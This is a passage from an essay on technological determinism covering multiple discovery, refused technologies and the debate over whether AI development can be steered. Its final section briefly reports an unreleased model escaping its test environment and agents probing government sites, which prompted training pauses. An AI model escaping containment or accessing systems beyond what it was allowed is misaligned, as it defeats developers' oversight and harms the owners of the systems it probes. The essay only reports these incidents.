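Ellul's claim that the technical system needs entertainment has the same gap. Films may make dull work bearable, but studios produce them because people buy tickets, which pays for more films. Studios would produce them even if every viewer had an interesting job.

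In the 1982 article *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory*, Elster wrote that functional analysis has no place in the social sciences because they have nothing like natural selection. He later argued that social conditions usually change too quickly for institutions to adapt fully to them. This rejection of functional analysis is too sweeping, since competition can remove some firms and armies and lead others to copy the winners. But it is fair to ask anyone who relies on such a process to show that it worked fast enough.

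The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can sometimes explain a thing by its benefits before we know the mechanism. If upward social mobility appeared in every society where it would increase prosperity, and only there, we would have good reason to think the benefit explained it. Elster came to accept this in principle, but pointed out that there are seldom enough cases to establish such a law. Capitalism, for instance, arose only once. The difficulty is even greater for Kelly, because technology has had only one worldwide history, so nobody can compare it with others to find out what technology in general "wants".

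Several theories of technological autonomy supply a mechanism. Dafoe's is selection, and Arthur's is increasing returns, which need not favour anything beneficial. Hughes and Winner both describe people who gain from a system and work to keep it going. Ellul's is self-augmentation, but he often goes beyond it and treats whatever helps the technical system as something the system has brought about.

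### Responsibility when nobody intended the result

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, told a court in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had been a "small cog" in a vast system. The judges rejected the excuse. Eichmann knew where the trains were going, and the system produced the deaths that its leaders intended.

Winner mentions a case from the Vietnam War in which this was not so. Officers had scheduled an air strike weeks earlier, nobody remembered to cancel it, and it ruined a diplomatic approach about peace. The pilots bombed on purpose but wrecked the diplomacy without meaning to, much as Davidson's man alerted the prowler. On List and Pettit's view, we can also say that the American government undertook to explore a settlement and then failed to act on that commitment. This criticism of the government as an organisation can be right even if no single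 official behaved badly. Silver cautions that calling a group an agent does not settle which of the things that happen in it are its actions, or whether it is a responsible agent.

It makes sense to hold a group responsible if it can understand a complaint and change what it does. A company can compensate its victims and rewrite its procedures, while blaming a thermostat or a market achieves nothing. But blaming the group risks replacing blame for its members. If three directors approved a dangerous product by the method that Pettit's workers used, all three might truthfully say they had opposed it, but they would still be answerable for using a method that could have this result and for carrying out the decision once they saw it.

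Systems that separate people from the results of their work can also weaken restraint. Winner describes American plans for an electronic battlefield in Vietnam, in which sensors would detect targets and an operator in a trailer, perhaps hundreds of miles away, would order attacks. A seismic sensor could not tell a truck full of weapons from a school bus. A retired general who had taken part in war games had the impression that officers whose weapons killed from a distance were much more willing to use enormous firepower, though Winner knew of no rigorous studies. If he was right, engineers and commanders who design such a system are partly responsible for how readily others will use it. Winner also doubts that teaching ethics to engineers will help much if their employers give them no chance to act on it.

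Where there is no organisation to blame, responsibility depends on what people know and can change. If a car kills a pedestrian at a badly designed junction, nobody may be at fault. By the fifth death, the council knows about the danger. If it can afford a crossing and does not build one, it is responsible for leaving the junction as it is, even though no councillor wanted anyone to die.

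## Historical evidence: repeated invention and refused technologies

Technology can be autonomous without being an agent if it would have developed in much the same way whatever people wanted. Nobody can rerun history to check, so historians and sociologists have studied inventions that several people made independently, which suggest that somebody would have made them anyway, and technologies that people could have had but did without.

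### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Sociologists call these multiple discoveries, or multiples. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched the years from 1420 to 1901 and found five claimants for the steamboat and six for the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable when its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

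In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He proposed, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples was the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work, so science had not depended on him for them.

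Merton could explain most lone discoveries by saying that other researchers were on the way to the same result and stopped when they heard about it. That must often be true, but it makes his hypothesis very hard to refute, because any lone discovery can be counted as an interrupted multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a description of the hypothesis as "apparently incorrigible". Some discoveries also count as multiples only because they are described loosely. Historians once credited about a dozen people with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1830s and 1840s, but the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn found that they had said quite different things.

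A list of multiples also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. The historian Derek de Solla Price applied a simple model of chance to Merton's cases. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery, and that on average m of them succeed. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k discoverers is

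P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Discoveries with three discoverers should therefore be m/3 times as common as those with two. Of Merton's 261 multiples, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, so m is about 0.85. The model then implies that, of the discoveries within researchers' reach, 21 per cent were made by two or more people, 36 per cent were made by one person, and 43 per cent were missed.

The Poisson model assumes that every discovery attracts equal effort, which is unlikely. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) used citations in more than 40 million journal articles to look for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work. It found that some discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict, and it treats this as support for Merton. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, and papers that do contain the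 same idea may not be independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classified 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of those 64 were cases of the same authors publishing their findings in several places.

### How often it happens

A better method is to start with all the ideas in a field and count how many had more than one discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to do this. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 per cent had been beaten to publication at least once, but only 1.2 per cent had already been beaten on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent.

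Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide unusually good data on repeated discovery. They normally deposit each finished model in a shared databank, where it stays confidential until publication, so the databank also records the teams that came second. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9 per cent of the proteins deposited between 1999 and 2017. The figure for American patents is far lower. The patent office used to hold a formal inquiry when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 such inquiries between 1998 and 2014, or about one for every 5,000 successful applications. This count probably misses many inventors who gave up before applying.

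Clancy used such figures to ask what would happen if the first discoverer had never started. If somebody else has a 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. The typical discovery is therefore far from inevitable, at least within a working lifetime.

Most discoveries are unimportant, but Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked only at major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions between 1800 and 1970 and searched for rivals to each inventor. For 105 of them, somebody else had at least described a plausible mechanism or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one person succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries, for example, independently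 discovered stainless steel. The rate of multiple invention changed little over the period and was similar for chemicals and machines.

The two sets of figures are compatible if important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein found that proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. If the yearly chance of a second discovery rises from 3 to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls from 54 to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge would be discovered without any particular person, but the details might not be. He thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance nobody can see beforehand, since few people look for them. Lemley similarly notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Vulcanised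 rubber may be one of these. Charles Goodyear found the process partly by accident, and his English rival Thomas Hancock began work only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that great inventors determine the course of technology. It is less informative about whether people's intentions do, because rival inventors usually wanted the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose telephone designs reached the patent office on the same day in 1876, had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire. Removing Bell would still leave Gray with the same aim. To test whether technology develops independently of everyone's intentions, we need groups of people who wanted different things or had little contact with one another.

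### When researchers could not read each other's work

The First World War divided scientists on the two sides. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85 per cent. In a study that Clancy describes, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended, although the laws of nature were the same for both.

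Soviet and American mathematicians worked in isolation from each other for much longer. Andrey Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow developed whole fields in which Americans did little. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

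Both superpowers built hydrogen bombs, satellites and nuclear submarines despite their different political systems. But they copied and spied on each other, and each wanted whatever might help it win a war. The overlap therefore supports Dafoe's theory of competition better than the idea that technology follows a fixed order by itself.

### Running the tape again

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the tape of life were rewound and played again, evolution would take a completely different course. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy applies this thought experiment to technology. He argues that the timing, order and details of inventions could easily have been different, but that the major technological paradigms, such as steam power or computing, would probably appear eventually.

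Clancy's case for contingency starts with the number of possible inventions. Most new technologies combine older ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The magazine Asterisk describes a historical "tech tree" that links more than 1,550 technologies to the earlier ones they drew on. These technologies could form about 1.2 million pairs and 619 million groups of three. Inventors can try only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and they often start from what they happen to know. Lock-in then helps some early choices keep their lead.

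The hourglass shows how long people can overlook a useful combination. It requires blown glass, which existed 2,000 years ago, and water clocks were already much older. But the earliest evidence for an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on a similar case, the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Its scientific ingredients had been available for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them. Two Soviet physicists did so independently at almost the same time, so by the 1950s the maser did not depend on Townes.

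Clancy counters that most combinations are useless, so the number of good ones may be small. Inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead and skip combinations that obviously won't work. Nature also has a limited set of regularities, which people can discover in many ways. A society that never built a steam engine might still learn from some other device that heat can do work.

Whether an invention is inevitable depends partly on how specifically we describe it. Some way of recording information is almost certain to appear in any large society, writing is likely, and the QWERTY keyboard is very unlikely. Kelly, who believes in inevitability, claims in *Progression of the Inevitable* only that the same "abstracted inventions" would return in roughly the same order. This claim is more modest than it sounds, because it leaves out the details, which include much of what people care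 about. For example, light-water reactors and their rivals all produce nuclear power, but they differ in their risks and in who can build them.

Kelly also separates invention from adoption. On his website, The Technium, he argues that people will prototype almost anything they can build, but that few of these inventions will spread. In 1970 AT&T offered a telephone with a screen and had very few customers for it. Lists of multiples show that people will invent the same thing repeatedly, but they provide little evidence about whether a society will adopt it. Constructivists can therefore accept most of what Ogburn and Thomas found and still hold that users and investors decide which inventions matter.

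### Societies that took other routes

The longest separations were between continents before 1492. People in the Americas and Eurasia independently developed farming, cities, calendars and writing, which Kelly counts as evidence of a set order. But the Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without wheeled vehicles or writing in the usual sense. Officials kept accounts on knotted cords, and runners and llamas carried messages and goods along an excellent road network.

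Matthijs Maas, a researcher on technology and law, has collected cases of this kind, which he calls technological divergence. They include the stick charts of Pacific navigators, and Cahokia, a large and powerful society on the Mississippi without a writing system. Maas argues that some of these differences were neither frivolous, nor due to local materials, nor dead ends. A determinist could still object that these societies were not really technological, so their history reveals little about ours. Maas replies in *No True Scotland* (2026) that nobody has found a defensible way to exclude them.

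He rejects several tests of a technological civilisation. Requiring monuments and roads defines such a civilisation by the technologies we expect to find, and excludes societies that carried out huge projects with little visible hierarchy. The builders of Silbury Hill, an artificial mound in England, devoted a share of their resources to it that one archaeologist compared to the American space programme. A test of lasting art favours people who built in stone. In the second century, Kushan builders near modern Peshawar put up a wooden tower perhaps 400 to 700 feet high, which eventually burned down after a lightning strike. A test of human welfare would exclude oppressive empires that were technically advanced, and a test of survival would exclude some famous states that fell to simpler neighbours.

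The most serious test of which societies' choices count is whether a society helped to bring about the industrial revolution. Heilbroner made this distinction, writing in 1994 that the effects of technical change before capitalism seem "more contingent" because no economic force field guided them. Maas answers that historians do not agree on what caused the industrial revolution. If cheap coal was decisive, only mining technology matters, but if the circulation of ideas was decisive, printing matters more. We therefore can't use the test to identify those societies. Maas also thinks that modern technology differs from earlier technology only in degree.

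Maas is right that determinists cannot exclude every society that developed differently and then claim that all technological societies developed the same way. The Inca show that human needs and the laws of nature allow more than one workable set of technologies. But Heilbroner and Dafoe's claim is about what happens under strong competition, so a society that had little contact with industrial rivals cannot refute it. In the 1530s Spanish invaders with steel weapons and horses, helped by local allies, smallpox and a civil war, overthrew the Inca state. Isolation had protected technical variety, and societies are far less isolated now.

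### Three cases from a survey of restraint

For modern societies, the better evidence comes from technologies that people turned down. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), also by Maas, surveys technological restraint, which he defines as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. It also covers delays and abandoned projects, such as a Soviet computer network and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. That caution is justified, since one of them is the supposed Tokugawa ban on firearms.

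Dutch millers were sawing timber with wind power by the end of the sixteenth century, but English millers hardly did so for most of the next two hundred years. Maas attributes this to a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanical sawmills. Hand sawyers also feared for their jobs, and in 1768 a crowd of them wrecked a new wind-powered mill at Limehouse in London. Parliament then made it a serious crime to destroy a mill, and steam-driven sawmills spread in the following century. Since nobody had decided that England should do without sawmills, this was a long delay rather than a case of restraint.

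The electric car may have failed for technical reasons. Around 1900, electric cars sold about as well in the United States as petrol ones, and Maas says they declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The difference in energy storage is a simpler explanation. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of lead-acid battery at that time held perhaps 25. Even if the engine wasted nine-tenths of the energy, petrol would deliver nearly 50 times as much for its weight. From 1912, electric starters also spared drivers from cranking petrol engines by hand, a chore that had been one of the main reasons to choose an electric car.

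Electric cars came back when lithium-ion batteries had become several times better, which supports the technical explanation. Culture still had some influence, because a short range is a serious fault only for people who want to drive long distances. As with the bicycle, the machine's properties determined whether it met the requirements buyers had set.

In the remaining case, governments did decide to hold back. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Journalists exposed the programme, the Senate held hearings, and in 1977 governments opened for signature a convention against using environmental changes as weapons. The flights had stopped five years before the convention, although Maas says treaties ended the programme. The convention did make it harder to start again, but its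 signatories probably gave up little, since nobody had shown that the seeding did much to slow the trucks.

### Do people give up only what they can replace?

Governments gave up chlorofluorocarbons when manufacturers could offer substitutes, and it is tempting to conclude that restraint works only where a substitute exists.

Nuclear power fits this rule fairly well. Austria completed a reactor at Zwentendorf but never ran it, because voters narrowly decided against starting it in 1978. Denmark dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. All four countries could get electricity in other ways, and Italy imported some from French reactors. But a substitute may be too expensive. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and bought large amounts of foreign gas,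 then began restarting some of the reactors in 2015.

Nuclear weapons fit the rule less well, because they have no full substitute. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of these governments had a partial substitute in an American promise of protection. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which kept troops there. South Africa, which had no such promise, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when the wars on its borders were ending and its leaders wanted to end the country's international isolation. Argentina and Brazil had each feared that the other might build a bomb, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

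If that agreement counts as a substitute for a bomb, then so does anything that persuades a government to stop, and the rule no longer excludes any outcome. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, but nine countries have them, so the restraint was by individual governments and not by humanity as a whole.

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, many people expected a human clone within a few years. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, describes a March 1998 magazine cover that showed an imaginary cloned girl, born in 1999. No one has yet confirmed the birth of a cloned human being. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, although there is no close substitute for a genetic copy of a particular person. Few people want such a copy, and fertility treatment and adoption meet most of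 the needs that cloning might have served.

Cloning is dangerous, so restraint is again not the only explanation for the absence of human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Researchers might have made the method safer if they had been free to practise on people, so the bans and the technical difficulty probably reinforced each other.

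These cases suggest a better rule, which is that people can give up a technology when they lose little by doing without it. A substitute can reduce the loss. If a technology is worth 100 to a country and the next best thing is worth 95, the country loses 5 by refusing it. The loss is no greater if the technology has no substitute but is worth only 5, as seems to be the case with human cloning. An agreement can also reduce the loss, because a bomb is worth much more to a country whose neighbour may be building one.

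This is close to what Dafoe's theory predicts, since competition harms only those who give up a real advantage. But it also offers important support for constructivists, because Argentina and Brazil did not wait for the competition between them to fade. Their inspections reduced the advantage either could expect from a bomb.

### What leaves no trace

Both kinds of evidence come from records that people had reasons to keep. Rival inventors go to court and write angry letters, so multiples are easy to find, especially among famous inventions. An invention that only one person thought of causes no such dispute, and one that nobody thought of leaves no record. This makes invention look more inevitable than it was. The records can also make it look less inevitable, because a researcher who reads that somebody else has succeeded may quietly drop the project, and a multiple that was about to happen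 looks like the work of one person.

Abandoned projects are even easier to miss. Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, says that "we see only the results" and wrongly assume no other path was possible. Maas adds that people remember the weapons that appeared and forget those that governments considered but did not pursue. When people hear of an abandoned weapon, they often assume it would never have worked. Maas therefore regards his survey as a low estimate.

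Even if that is right about the number of abandoned projects, the survey may not understate restraint, because a researcher looking for restraint will also collect inventions that were simply bad, as the electric car of 1910 may have been. The survey's roughly 160 cases are evidence that people can turn down a technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples has the same weakness as evidence of repeated invention. Estimating either frequency would require starting with a complete set of proposals, such as every weapon that one army seriously considered in a certain decade, and tracing what happened to each.

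### Delay and refusal

A refusal prevents a technology's adoption rather than postponing it, but while it is still in force it cannot be distinguished from a long delay. In 1980 the Swedish parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. By 2010 only two of the twelve had closed, and that year parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Austria has refused nuclear power since 1978, but it may not always do so.

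Determinists can therefore protect their view by saying that every technology will come eventually. But a prediction with no date is almost impossible to test, and of little use to the people living through the delay. Delay can also weaken the prediction, because another technology may take the lead in the meantime and keep it. Sometimes the delayed technology does catch up. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have lost decades because early funding and computer hardware suited a rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks became dominant anyway, as Clancy's argument would lead us to expect of a major paradigm.

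Austria and Denmark are evidence against Ellul's claim that modern societies will not tolerate moral limits on technique. Both are rich countries that could have used nuclear power, but they have done without it for more than forty years, partly for moral reasons. Their choices do not refute his broader claim about technique as a whole, since both countries kept looking for efficient ways to generate electricity, as Denmark did with wind turbines.

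Winner would find these refusals less surprising, since he thought people could wake up and treat technology as they treat legislation. The timing of the decisions also supports Hughes. Austria and Denmark refused nuclear power before they had come to depend on it, and lost only one unused power station and some plans. By the 1980s France got most of its electricity from reactors, and would have had to replace a large part of its power system to give up nuclear power.

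## Whether the development of AI can be steered

Austria gave up nuclear power without losing much, and people now disagree about whether any country could do the same with AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that none can. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not keep from reaching the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

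### From "it will happen" to "hurry it along"

The essay is short, and its argument is easier to test as a list of steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, which largely fixes the order in which people can invent things.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon takes the next step.
3. If a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
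4. AI that replaces workers completely will eventually be far more competitive than AI that helps them.
5. Full automation of the economy is therefore inevitable.
6. Full automation would do much more good than harm.
7. People should therefore hasten it.

The claims about the order of invention rest on the same kind of evidence as the lists of multiples. Barnett and colleagues add that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT-4 model in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power became available. But, as with the telephone, somebody still had to want the result and pay for it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began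 as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI forward by decades. Nobody can check that figure, but if it is even partly right, the timing of AI was not predetermined.

Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed irrigation, street grids and professional armies without contact with each other. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, yet never used carts. This is a good answer to the claim that societies with the same problem usually settle on the same solution, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that people will invent nearly everything within their reach, since Mesoamericans did invent the wheel.

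### Can anyone refuse a decisive advantage?

Barnett and colleagues accept that Americans nearly gave up nuclear power and that nobody clones people. They explain that nuclear power had good substitutes, while cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage. The history of restraint similarly suggests that people can give up a technology when they lose little by doing without it.

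The essay lists failures to control technologies that offer more. Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s. People could copy each of these cheaply and in secret. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) takes huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make, so governments can watch it more easily than they could watch smugglers with drawings of a loom. They lose this advantage once training ends, because the finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

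Nuclear weapons are a better example for Barnett and colleagues, because they have no substitute. But most governments that considered a bomb went without one, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Governments failed to prevent the weapon, yet they have limited its numbers and its use, and such limits are a large part of what people want from steering AI.

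Drago objects that defenders of this claim can decide in hindsight which advantages were decisive, a problem that Dafoe's theory shares. The objection is fair for the past cases, but Barnett and colleagues make a prediction about AI, that any nation that doesn't adopt it will quickly fall far behind. Their essay would be wrong if a few rich countries severely restricted AI and were still rich decades later.

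### Helping workers or replacing them

Barnett and colleagues argue that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them. They compare a cleaner who has better tools with a robot that cleans alone. The cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

Whether the robot replaces the cleaner depends on what it costs. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour, uses tools that cost another $1 an hour, and cleans three rooms an hour, so each room costs $7. A robot that cleans one room an hour is cheaper if it costs less than $7 an hour to run. Robots will probably get cheaper, so the prediction is plausible. But if the robot cost $5 an hour, a tax of $3 an hour would keep the cleaner competitive. A country could keep such a tax much more easily for cleaning, which has to be done on site, than for software, which customers can buy from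 abroad.

Drago wants people to develop competitive alternatives to full automation. These alternatives include AI that works for one person and learns from that person's knowledge, small models that people run on their own computers, and powerful systems for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Drago cites renewable energy as a precedent. Governments subsidised solar panels before the panels were competitive, and they became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. If a product's cost falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles, ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. As in Arthur's model of lock-in, early support can determine which technology leads later.

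One weakness of the comparison with solar power is that investment in better AI assistants may also produce better replacements for workers, because the same model can help a programmer or replace one. Money spent on solar panels does nothing to improve coal-fired power stations. Drago also relied on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and that part of the case is out of date. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that, by the end of November 2026, AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859.

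### Why "inevitable" does not mean "the sooner the better"

Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. Barnett and colleagues say that people can delay it, and that the one real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. Since the timing is open on their own account, the case for haste has to rest on its benefits. They devote about two paragraphs to these, promising medical cures, longer lives and greater joy.

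The case for waiting is that people could use the time to make a good result more likely. Suppose automation has an 80 per cent chance of going well, in which case it brings one unit of benefit a year until 200 years from now, and otherwise brings nothing. Starting now is worth an expected 0.80 × 200 = 160 units. Waiting five years leaves 195 years of benefit, so waiting is better if preparation raises the chance of success above 160/195, or about 82 per cent. If we count only the next 50 years, the chance would have to rise above 40/45, or about 89 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has more reason to hurry than someone who cares about later centuries. Both need an estimate of how much waiting would raise the chance of success, which Barnett and colleagues do not offer.

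The 80 per cent is invented, but Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, had earlier guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below the level needed to stay alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100, in an article that Drago quotes. If AI can do every job, the supply of workers is practically unlimited, while land and energy are not, so an hour of human work may earn very little. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, charity and public support, since governments already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that governments have looked after their people partly because they needed their work. Many states that live off oil do not need their citizens' work, and often treat them badly.

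*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point, which is awkward for Barnett and colleagues because its premise is close to theirs. Its premise is that how a society produces things largely shapes how people live. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and must agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat on its own. A consistent determinist should therefore expect life to change a great deal, and possibly for the worse, once rulers no longer depend on anyone's labour.

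The same essay argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, whereas the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay favours moving quickly in some cases, such as deploying self-driving cars, because delay also leads to deaths. It objects only to people who speed up a dangerous change while presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

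### Small causes and better coordination

Some critics of Mechanize think that individuals can affect history too much for its destination to be fixed. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, he might have started a nuclear war that ended industrial society in much of the world, along with its research on computers.

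The example shows that one person can matter enormously, but it does not show that this is common. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, small events early on can decide which technology wins, but later ones no longer change the result. Describing the future as a valley, where every starting point leads to the same outcome, assumes that we have already reached that later stage.

Another objection is that humanity may become better at acting deliberately. Barnett and colleagues conclude from past failures that giving up a transformative technology "seems to be beyond our capabilities". But those capabilities have changed before, and governments can now use satellites and inspectors to check agreements that nobody could have checked in 1900. AI might also help people forecast dangers and bargain over them. So far this is more a hope than a finding, since the same tools also help rivals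 compete.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this explains the argument, because talented researchers are scarce and are easier to recruit if they believe that somebody else would do the work anyway. Drago calls the view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved, and adds that people who truly thought their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. This last point is mistaken, because people can believe that something is inevitable and still want it to happen sooner. A company's interest in an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

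Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that determinism hides the decisions and the power behind a change, making choices look inevitable. In a British survey by Devlin's institute, 70 per cent of respondents said that it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. They are probably right, since employers and phone makers build it into things that people have to use. But this concerns only what one person can do alone. A city can reduce traffic jams by charging a toll, even if a single driver can't avoid them, and Devlin accordingly recommends lawsuits, protests and letters to members of parliament.

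Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, treats predictions by technology executives as bids for power. An executive who says that a product will transform the world is selling it, and customers who believe the prediction may make it come true by buying the product. But belief alone is often not enough. Camera glasses, Véliz's own example, failed in the market despite their makers' confidence.

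Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined how often leaders of the AI industry write in this way. From an initial list of 19 executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina selected the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts from each. Pérez-Urbina marked the sentences that expressed great faith in technology and those that questioned it, counted them per 1,000 words, and gave some kinds double weight. Ten of the 14 texts contained both promises of a nearly perfect future and the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen texts acknowledged risks, but all of them then justified the risks, played them down or proposed more technology as the answer.

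The study supports Devlin's suspicion only in part. Its category for "inevitable" progress also includes sentences that merely call technology essential or primary, so the study can't show how many of the writers are determinists. The leaders also differed widely. The investor Marc Andreessen conceded nothing to critics, while a 2023 text by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was strongly critical. Five of the seven writers did become more enthusiastic over time. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that the texts persuaded anyone.

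### Three trillion dollars of momentum

Hughes would have paid more attention to the contracts executives have signed than to what they write. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment and energy to run them. Leases that have yet to begin make up $1.3 trillion, and some leases run for 30 years. A July count came to about $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so adding it accounts for part of the increase. The total includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

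This money is in addition to what the industry has already spent, which Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put at more than $1 trillion by July. A signed lease has much the same effect as sunk capital. Like the owner of an old power station, a company that would owe rent on a data centre even after closing it will keep it open as long as customers pay more than its running costs, and will look for more customers.

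The commitments therefore make it likely that companies will keep using a vast amount of computing power. They have much less effect on how that power is used, since the same data centre can run a model that helps a doctor or one that replaces a clerk. But they may influence which customers the companies look for. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off. Companies in that position need large revenues soon, and for many of their customers, wages are the largest cost they could cut. If the companies promote automation because they have data centres to fill, that will be what Winner calls reverse adaptation.

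So far, the spending has sped up AI development and made a reversal expensive. It doesn't show that nobody is in charge. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier because its managers decided to increase them, and those managers could decide to stop signing new ones.

### The pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported that the pause was to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes a second pause in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September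 to 1 October and says it covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

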